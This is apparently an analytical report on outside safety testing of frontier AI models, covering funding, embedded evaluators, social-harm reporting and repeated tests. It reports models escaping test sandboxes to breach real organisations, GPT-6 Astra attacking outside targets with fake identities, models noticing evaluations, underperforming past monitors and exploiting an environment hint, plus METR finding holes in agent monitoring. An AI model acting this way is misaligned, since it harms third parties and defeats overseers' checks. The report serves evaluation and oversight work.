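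The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that the company thinks "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic's share works out to at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the annual budget of the American government's testing center. Unless public or pooled funding grows a great deal, developers are likely to keep paying for most outside testing.

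On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter about what should make an evaluator independent. They asked that frontier AI companies not own or govern evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant business with those companies, and that no payment depend on the findings. The letter doesn't rule out all payment. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so the second condition is the one to check in its case.

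Illinois law takes a similar approach. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's rules on frontier AI. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can pay the auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The financial restrictions rule out the most blatant conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

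METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's publications provide some evidence of its independence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the well-known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

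One critical review can't establish whether unpaid evaluators are tougher in general. A better test would compare paid and unpaid evaluators of the same model on the same risk, with similar access. Without that comparison, the case against developer funding relies mostly on a strong analogy with auditing. AI evaluators are in a worse position than auditors in at least one way, because they often can't do the work at all unless the developer gives them access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that the developer controls the terms even when it doesn't pay the evaluator.

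Developers have a reasonable case for choosing their own specialists. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the right test depends on the model, the risk and how close the model is to a dangerous threshold. The developer usually has this information first. If a company has no virologists and its new model seems unusually good at virology, it makes sense to contact SecureBio the same day rather than wait for a committee to assign an evaluator.

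Much of the dispute depends on the purpose of the test. The Forum describes three purposes: to confirm the developer's own findings, to try different methods on the same claim, or to supply expertise that the developer lacks. A contractor hired for missing expertise doesn't need to be neutral, as long as the company doesn't present the result as an independent check. The choice of reviewer and the control of the money matter much more when an outsider is hired to confirm that the company's own safety case is sound. A pooled fund would be most useful for this kind of test. System cards often don't explain which purpose a test served, so the three are hard to separate on a map.

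### When developers share a contractor

At first, a pooled fund would probably hire many of the firms that developers hire now, because it would not immediately create new specialists. A shared evaluator is useful because it can run the same tasks on models from different companies, but a mistake in its methods can also affect several companies.

Cyber testing has shown how serious a mistake in a test setup can be. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the incidents of summer 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing cyber evaluations had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta, in which a misconfigured environment let a model compromise another company's systems. The summary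 attributes the incidents to the environments and does not name any contractor.

Irregular tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and Muse Spark for Meta, and it helped UK AISI develop its advanced cyber tasks. This overlap isn't evidence of any fault at Irregular, but an error in its methods could affect results at all three organizations. For example, if a contractor reused a faulty configuration in tests for two companies, models from both could get out in the same way, and each company might investigate its own case as an isolated accident.

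A coverage matrix doesn't show this kind of dependence because it records the number of testers, not what they share. To find a shared point of failure, whoever compiles the matrix would also need to know who wrote the tasks, who built the environment and who operated it, which could be three different organizations.

An accident can also stop testing temporarily. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and resumed them with new controls at the end of August. If a problem at one contractor led several developers to pause, a risk that appears to have three or four testers could lose most of them in the same week.

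### Working inside the developer

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely, by sending it requests through an interface. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks are hard to assess any other way. For example, whether an AI agent could sabotage research inside a company depends on its permissions, the software that monitors it and who reads the alerts, and an evaluator who has only a copy of the model can't see these.

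In March 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. One was an error in how a monitoring system identified agent traffic, which METR thought would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, let some of its own staff read a redacted version, and published more detailed findings in May (METR, 2026).

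Around the same time, METR ran a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, so that METR could assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are helpful because they give readers some idea of what a redacted passage might contain.

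The next embedded assessment followed an accident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how it happened. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to analyze that they had to hand much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

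By October the arrangement at Anthropic had become more lasting. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

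- Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report.
- At the middle level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact some material, but they can object to the redactions in public.
- METR is at the highest level, with employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

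These terms followed a dispute. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The same facts can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk, so a company could easily use a right to redact to hide bad news. Letting METR publicly challenge a redaction is a sensible compromise, although readers still won't know what was removed.

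Evaluators who work for competing companies could also carry secrets from one to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps the model architecture from METR for this reason. METR also prevents its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. Accenture will face the same issue, because it plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

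Embedded assessments could fill some of the biggest gaps in the map, especially for models that companies use internally and haven't released. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models themselves, all of which fall under loss of control. METR has also proposed studying how much AI is accelerating research inside a company. That would give outsiders a view of automated AI research, where Anthropic's own assessment relies on judgments that nobody outside the company can repeat.

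The entries would not fit neatly into a matrix with one table per model. If METR finds a hole in Anthropic's monitoring, the result applies to Anthropic and whatever models it was running at the time. The result may also be out of date as soon as someone fixes the hole. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A map would need to give the date, the company and the systems the evaluators examined for each result.

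Other cells would stay empty because an evaluator working in Anthropic's office can't observe how a hospital or a bank uses Claude. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that if embedded work becomes the normal form of independent evaluation, outside testing will serve a few frontier developers and neglect the businesses and the public that use their models.

Embedded assessments also need staff, and few organizations can do them. Charnock and colleagues expect that some evaluators will have to take people off other work, such as testing models before release. METR's output this year is consistent with that. A map of who tests which risks could therefore have a detailed entry for loss of control at Anthropic, but fewer METR entries for other developers' new models.

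## Who tests for bias, privacy and other social harms?

Outsiders publish most of the detailed tests for social harms, while developers report few. This is the main finding of a study by Reuel and colleagues that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. They scored 186 release reports and 248 later sources on seven social dimensions, including bias and the labor of data workers and content moderators. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

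Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item independently, they agreed 85% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. The scores are therefore fairly reliable, but it is harder to decide what to conclude from the averages.

### What developers report at release

Half of the release reports mention sensitive content, and hardly any mention labor. The last column, calculated from the paper's quarterly averages, excludes reports that scored zero.

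| Dimension | Reports that mention it, out of 186 | Average score where mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1.8 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 1.2 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance | 65 (35%) | 2.0 |
| Bias | 61 (33%) | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 1.6 |
| Labor | 15 (8.06%) | 1.5 |

Financial costs rank second mainly because the criterion is easy to meet. A report gets a 1 if it names the type of chip or the training time, which a reader could use to estimate the cost. The average score was 1.2, so few developers reported more than this.

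Developers also differ a great deal from one another. These are some of the averages for their release reports, with zeros included:

| Developer (number of models) | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environment | All seven dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (15) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta (8) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| Cohere (6) | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
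| DeepSeek (5) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI (17) | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic (9) | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| xAI (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eleven of the 54 developers in the study, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero on everything.

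The overall averages are a poor guide to who tests for bias. DeepSeek has a higher overall average than Anthropic because it reported more about privacy and costs, but Anthropic scores higher in each of the first three columns. On those three columns alone, Cohere scores slightly higher than Google.

Cohere and NVIDIA are the two developers whose safety frameworks name discrimination as a risk. Cohere's release reports are among the most detailed on bias and unequal performance. NVIDIA's reports have nothing on either, but this doesn't show that the company broke a promise, because they cover only two models, which it may have released before it adopted its framework.

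### How far apart are developers and outsiders?

Reuel and colleagues give an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reports and 2.64 for third-party ones. The 0.77 seems inconsistent with the paper's sector averages, which are 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for industry and nonprofits, and 0.36 for government developers. An average across all four sectors would have to be below 0.77, because the other three score lower than academia.

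The explanation seems to be that the sector figures cover only what developers published at release, while the 0.77 also includes results that they published later. The release reports supply 186 × 7 = 1,302 scores, with an average of 0.56. Later first-party sources supply another 191. To bring the combined average up to 0.77, the later scores would have to average about 2.2:

(1,302 × 0.56 + 191 × 2.2) ÷ 1,493 = 0.77

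That is plausible, because the researchers note that developers' later reports tend to be more comprehensive. The match with the academic average is a coincidence. The right figure for what a buyer could read on the day a model came out is 0.56.

The comparison with the outside papers' average of 2.64 is also lopsided, because developers get zeros for the subjects they skip, while outside papers entered the data only if they contained a test. Of the 1,302 release scores, 873 are zeros, and the other 429 average about 1.7. Without the zeros, outside papers still give more detail, but the gap is 0.9 points instead of 2.1. More than half of the gap at release comes from developers reporting nothing on a subject, and the rest comes from developers giving less detail when they do report.

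Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between developers and countries. They estimate that in six of the seven dimensions, the odds of a higher score are 9 to 106 times lower for a developer's own report than for an outsider's. They write that the gap persists in all seven, but their main estimate of the gap for labor is close to zero and very uncertain, since outsiders have published almost nothing about labor either. The model also probably can't correct for how outside papers got into the data.

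### Is reporting getting worse?

The researchers conclude that developers now report less than they used to, especially about bias and the environment. Their table of quarterly averages gives some support for this. Here it is by year, with each quarter weighted by its number of models:

| Year | Models | All seven dimensions | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
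| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The quarterly averages are much less regular. The overall average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest for any quarter with more than one model, then rose to 0.66 in the third quarter, the highest since early 2024. A study would therefore have found a collapse if it stopped in June, but a recovery if it looked only at the last two quarters.

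Neither quarter is strong evidence, because the mix of developers changes from one to the next. The third quarter has only 11 models. If the developer of one of them had reported fully on three dimensions it left out, the quarter's average would have been 0.12 higher.

The evidence is strongest for the decline in environmental reporting. Its score was 0.18 in that third quarter, while the bias score reached 1.09, its highest since early 2023. Reuel and colleagues' table shows most of the environmental drop happening before the third quarter of 2023, although they place it after. The score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, then stayed roughly level until 2025. With only 17 models in 2022, a few developers with unusually good environmental reports could account for much of the early peak.

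Following one developer over time gives better evidence on bias, because it avoids the problem of a changing mix of developers. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The researchers found similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

### What outsiders can measure

To test a chatbot for bias, an outsider needs only to send it prompts and study the answers. The same goes for hate speech and for worse answers in some languages or dialects. Nobody can find out that way how many people labeled the training data or what the company paid them. Anthropic's row in the data shows the split:

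| Dimension | Average in Anthropic's release reports | Average in outside results | Number of outside results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.9 | 101 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 2.9 | 36 |
| Bias | 1.22 | 2.8 | 29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Environment | 0.00 | – | 0 |
| Labor | 0.00 | – | 0 |

Outsiders make up for Anthropic's thin reporting in the first three rows. In the last two, neither side has reported anything.

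Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model's environmental impact. All ten of Alibaba's models in the study are open, and outsiders have published 18 environmental results for them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model and measure the electricity it uses. The energy used in training is harder to establish without the developer's records. Even a developer may not know its exact emissions. One interviewee at a for-profit company said that some computing providers won't reveal a data center's zip code, and without the location it is hard to know how clean the electricity is.

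Outside evaluators also focus on widely used models. They test American models most, then Chinese ones, and within each country they favor well-known developers. The study has 134 outside results on sensitive content for Alibaba and one for BAAI, a Chinese nonprofit. Part of this gap is because Alibaba has released ten models and BAAI only one, but if a little-known developer reports nothing about bias, a university is unlikely to test for it instead.

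### Why developers leave things out

Interviewees gave several reasons for the silence. One, who works on model design at a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias gets reasonable attention but that the company plays it down in the current political climate. Another said companies have stopped reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content is the exception. Interviewees said this is because toxic answers can damage a company's reputation and are relatively easy to measure.

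Others blamed a lack of staff or good tests. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labor, where they think even a willing developer would struggle because reliable methods are lacking. They treat the environment differently because developers reported on it a few years ago and so evidently know how to.

The excuse is more convincing for privacy than for labor. Measuring how much private information a model has memorized is a hard technical problem, but a company that employs data workers, directly or through a contractor, could say how many it has and in which countries without inventing a new method. The paper lists existing standards for judging data work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. Cost and embarrassment seem at least as likely as technical difficulty to explain why only 15 of 186 reports mention labor.

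Ten interviews can suggest reasons but can't show how common each one is. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and seven of the ten work in the United States. The researchers describe the group as representatives of model developers, but two of the ten work in academia and one works at a civil society organization. Those three don't make companies' choices, though they can report what they have seen of them.

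### Two sets of maps

The study scores reporting rather than test quality, and it leaves out UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, whose reports deal mostly with other risks. The Future of Life Institute's table of dangerous-capability tests has the opposite limitation, since none of its five domains shares a heading with the study's seven dimensions.

All nine companies in the Institute's table also appear in the social-impact data, so it is possible to compare them. xAI reported tests in three of the five dangerous-capability domains, but its release reports scored zero on all seven social dimensions. DeepSeek reported no dangerous-capability tests and has a higher social-impact average than OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone with only one of the maps could come away with the wrong idea of either company. (The social-impact data end in 2025 and the Institute assessed newer models, so the contrast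 may have changed since.)

UK AISI's studies of sycophancy and of whether chatbots mislead voters have no obvious place among the seven social dimensions, which exclude effects on people's trust and on society at large. Sycophancy also has no column of its own in the Institute's table. An official who combined the two maps would still miss much of what is known about how chatbots affect the people who talk to them.

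### The 2024 review and its three gaps

An older review by Google DeepMind researchers, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covered both kinds of risk, with categories ranging from toxic language to weapons and the environment. It collected more than 200 evaluations published in English between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and included only those that someone had used on a generative AI system.

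They surveyed evaluations rather than models, so they could show that a kind of test existed but not whether anyone had run it on a particular product. They found gaps in the evaluation of media other than text, certain risks, and the context in which people use AI.

Most evaluations covered only text. The review found four for audio and none for video, though systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. Harm can also come from a combination of media. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people, so testing the words and the image separately would miss it. Rauh and colleagues suggested transcribing speech and captioning images so that existing text tests could be used. They also warned that a transcript doesn't record sarcasm or reveal that a voice imitates a real person, and that captions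 can introduce bias. If the captioning system tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, the test will find a bias that came from the captions.

The second gap was in the risks covered. There were 95 evaluations of toxic or unfair portrayals of people, but few of malicious use, of threats to human autonomy such as manipulation, or of economic and environmental harm. Even the 95 were narrow, since 23% of them measured whether a model links occupations with one of two genders. Researchers built two of the best-known tests of this kind, Winogender and Winobias, to study how well language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers then adopted them as general tests of social bias, and similar tests followed for image generators. A model could do well on all of these tests and still be biased about religion, age or disability.

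The third gap was that few evaluations looked at the context in which models are used. In an earlier version of the review, Google DeepMind (2023) counted 85.6% of evaluations as tests of what the model can do by itself, 9.1% as tests of how people interact with it, and 5.3% as tests of its wider effects on society.

Later work has narrowed the second gap most, but unevenly. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's table reported both biological and cyber tests, so malicious use is no longer neglected at the largest developers. Testing for manipulation has improved less, and only two of the nine clearly reported it. Environmental reporting by developers has declined.

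Google DeepMind and UK AISI have made some progress on context. Google DeepMind has measured whether its model changes participants' beliefs, and UK AISI has run a large study of persuasion. Both concern influence on individuals, but effects on workplaces or public services are harder to study before a model is widely used. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues still considered the available methods insufficient for judging how AI systems behave in real use in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (March 2025). Weidinger also worked on the 2024 review, so this isn't a fully independent assessment of the gap.

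The evidence is thinnest for images, audio and video. The social-impact study includes nine outside results on bias for CompVis, the German university group behind the Stable Diffusion image generator. Most of them probably postdate the review, because Reuel and colleagues limited their main search for outside papers to 2024 onward. That suggests some progress for images. There is less evidence for video. Genmo and Lightricks, which make video generators, each have one model in the study, and neither reported anything at release about bias, sensitive content or unequal performance.

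## How much testing is repeated, and when is repetition useful?

Few organizations have tested video generators, but nine outside organizations tested GPT-5, OpenAI's leading language model of August 2025. The Future of Life Institute listed them in the edition of its Index from late 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described work by five named outside testers and four unnamed red-teaming firms, which attack a model to find its weak points. Sorted by what each organization tested, the two lists look like this:

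| What they tested | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical abilities | SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI | SecureBio |
| Cyber abilities | Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | Irregular |
| Safeguards | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI | Gray Swan, SecureBio, four unnamed firms |
| Loss of control | METR, Apollo Research | UK AISI, Apollo Research |
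| Automated AI research | METR | – |
| Content and psychosocial harms | Microsoft's AI Red Team | – |
| **Total entries** | 14 | 10 |

Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, so the same firm appears under cyber in both columns. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* broadly supports the GPT-5 list. It includes autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity among the areas outsiders assessed, and it mentions tests by METR and SecureBio.

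Someone else could count the testers differently. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both tried to get past GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, so a map without a separate row for safeguards might list them under biology and raise the number of outside biology testers from three to five. Microsoft's scope included "Frontier Harms", which could mean biology, cyber or both. Gray Swan may be one of the four unnamed firms, in which case GPT-6 Astra had eight outside testers, not nine. UK AISI published its own cyber results for GPT-6 Astra, so a count based only on OpenAI's card leaves out one tester.

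The number of outside testers barely changed in a year, but what they tested did. Safeguards account for six of the ten entries for GPT-6 Astra, while biology went from three outside testers to one, then back up to two for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card still had separate sections for three outside cyber testers, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI. Automated AI research lost its only outside tester. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold in that domain.

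OpenAI's models get unusually many testers. The Institute's list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same edition, has only UK AISI and Apollo. Both tested for misalignment and looked at evaluation awareness, which is whether a model notices that it is being tested. An Anthropic system card from early 2026 lists a third outside tester, Andon Labs.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Organizations would share some domains even if they drew them from a hat. Suppose one organization covers a of D domains and another covers b. Each domain that the second one draws has a chance of a/D of being among the first one's, so

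expected overlap = a × b ÷ D

If one organization covered four of eight domains and another covered three, each choosing at random, they would share 1.5 domains on average (4 × 3 ÷ 8). They would share one or two domains 86% of the time and all three only 7% of the time.

CAISI and UK AISI appear in the same three of the six rows for GPT-5. If each had been assigned three rows at random, they would share 1.5 rows on average and all three about 5% of the time, so the match probably isn't an accident.

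The overlap could have several causes. The two institutes may have failed to tell each other their plans. But they had agreed in 2024 to test models together, so the overlap may have been deliberate. Each may also have chosen the same risks independently, since both governments worry most about weapons and cyberattacks and hold classified knowledge about them that private testers lack. Or OpenAI may have asked both for help with the same things. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the institutes ran the same tasks and whether they had planned to.

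Applying the formula to all 36 pairs of GPT-5's testers and adding up the results gives 14 expected overlaps. The table has 13. Overall, outside testing of GPT-5 was about as repetitive as it would have been if the testers had chosen what to test at random. The specialists didn't choose at random, though, since SecureBio, for example, was never going to test AI research.

The baseline also depends on the list of domains. If a mapmaker added six more domains that none of the nine had tested, the expected overlap would fall to 7 while the actual overlap stayed at 13, and the testing of GPT-5 would look heavily duplicated.

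### When a second test helps

A count of overlaps treats every repeat alike, but a repeat is worth more if it can catch what the first test missed. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of two tests has a probability p of missing it. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it with probability p². If the misses tend to happen together, with correlation r, the probability is higher:

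P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two misses. A single miss has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying that by r gives the part that the two tests share. The probability that the second test catches a danger the first one missed works out to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.3:

| Correlation r | Both tests miss | Second test catches what the first missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
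| 0 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0% |

At r = 1 the second test is worthless for finding the danger, however many people worked on it.

A weaker second test can therefore be the better choice if it works differently from the first. If the first test misses 30% of dangers and the second misses 50% independently of the first, together they leave 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% undetected. A second test that misses only 30%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, would leave 19.5% undetected.

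Repeating tests increases the chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, two independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. A developer that delays a release after any warning would nearly double its unnecessary delays by adding a second test.

### What makes tests fail together

Shared tasks are the most obvious cause of repeated testing. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 322 virology questions written for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio also ran its own test on the model. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8%, and SecureBio reported 57.8%.

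The two figures treat refusals differently. When OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, its score rises to 63.1%, which implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. Doing the same to OpenAI's result gives

55.8 ÷ (100 − 7.3) = 60.2%

The scores remain close, so both teams probably ran the questions properly. But if answering the questions well has little to do with being able to make a weapon, both teams have misjudged the risk in the same way.

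Developers often use the same biology benchmarks, like this one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies sometimes report the same benchmark differently, and gives versions of SecureBio's virology test as an example.

SecureBio's other tasks added more new information because they tested an ability that OpenAI's question sets on laboratory work could not measure. SecureBio's testers found that a version of GPT-6 Astra that had not been trained to refuse requests could rebuild published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

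Testers who use the same environment can also repeat the same error. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one would, from an environment setting with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI retired the test. An outsider who reran it in the same environment would have reproduced the error.

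Two testers may also both underestimate what a model can do if the developer gives them a version that refuses most dangerous requests.

Repeating a test with different organizations can't remove errors that come from the model's own behavior. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, five independent organizations can all miss the same problem. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so in ways that monitors designed to catch this mostly failed to detect. The experiment doesn't show that the model ever did this without being told to.

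### Where testers agreed and where they differed

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests it had built for its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight.

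According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often than o3 did, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to trick past their safeguards, and it includes o4-mini among the resistant models. Both accounts can be right because a model may resist tricks and still comply too readily with a plain request.

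A rival's tests are likely to miss different problems than the developer's own, which keeps r low. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar reason for the exchange, saying that it exposes each company's models to new scenarios. A rival also has little reason to hide bad results, though two companies about to publish reports on each other might both be lenient. The exchange came too late to affect any release decision, since all the models were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

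Two tests of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 gave opposite impressions of whether the model stays within its assigned limits. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Going by this test, OpenAI had largely fixed the problem.

UK AISI simulated a hard cyber evaluation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

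Neither result is wrong, but both tests have limits. OpenAI's test used two planted targets, and the company warns that a rate of zero there doesn't prove the model would respect every limit. In AISI's test, the model often considered whether the setting was simulated and may have acted differently as a result. AISI got new information by building a different test, whereas rerunning OpenAI's would most likely have produced another zero.

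Developers sometimes report more alarming results than outside testers do. Irregular, an independent tester, found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts reported that the model broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours and into a browser after 29 hours, then needed another 12 to make the browser attack work on the official release. Someone who relied only on Irregular's result would have underestimated the model. OpenAI let the model use the web and run up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it in a sandbox without public internet access. The targets probably differed as well.

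Two other cases are harder to interpret:

- Microsoft's red team found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. CyberScoop quotes another tester, Gojsalic, who called the model "terrible" after his team's scan and put it level with some open-source models or below them. Microsoft invests in OpenAI, and anyone who sells security scans can benefit from a frightening result. The two teams may also have tested different versions or different kinds of attack.
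- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, concludes that the model remains well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research, and adds that METR's testing was consistent with this. Here the developer is reporting that the outsider agreed. That agreement is worth most if METR used its own tasks, and less if it mainly reviewed Anthropic's.

### What repetition costs

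Little evidence has been published on what testing costs. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives no spending or staff hours for outside tests. It gives a partial figure for one internal effort, in which automated attackers searched for ways around the safeguards. Running the model under attack took about 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, not counting the computing the attackers used. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would be about $400,000.

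Some invented numbers show how much r matters to whether such a sum is well spent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability, and both tests miss it 30% of the time. The probability that a second test finds something the first missed is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 − r)

At r = 0 this is 2.1%, so a $400,000 test pays for itself if catching the danger is worth at least $19 million. That threshold rises to $38 million at r = 0.5 and $190 million at r = 0.9. Discovering that a model can help someone build a biological weapon could easily be worth that much. For most other harms, a near-copy of an existing test is harder to justify.

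Repeat tests use specialists, who are probably scarcer than money and could be testing something else. If a danger is real, the first test in its domain has a 70% chance of finding it. A second test adds at most 21 percentage points, and only 10.5 if r is 0.5. If two dangers are equally likely and equally bad, a first test for one is therefore worth between three and seven times as much as a repeat test for the other. This favors testing neglected risks, but a virologist can't do much about most of them, and funders can move money between domains more easily than evaluators can move people.

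Testing time is short as well. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and wrote that the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way because of the limited time and the model's evaluation awareness. UK AISI couldn't finish testing whether the model can evade monitoring during long tasks. One tester with six days might have learned more than two testers who each had three days and tried the same things.

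Developers' staff have to support outside testing by preparing special versions of the model and checking their summaries with the evaluators. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also tried to reproduce outsiders' early findings and compared them with its own. That takes more work, but it makes a repeated test much more useful because both sides can find out why their results differ. No company has said how many hours it spends on such support, so complaints that outside testing is a burden can't currently be checked.

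### What repetition is good for

Developers make honest mistakes. On September 22, 19 days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because someone had misconfigured the test. It also found that a public grader it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't properly identify which software flaw a model had exploited. OpenAI caught and disclosed both errors itself. An independent tester who set up the tests from scratch might have caught them sooner.

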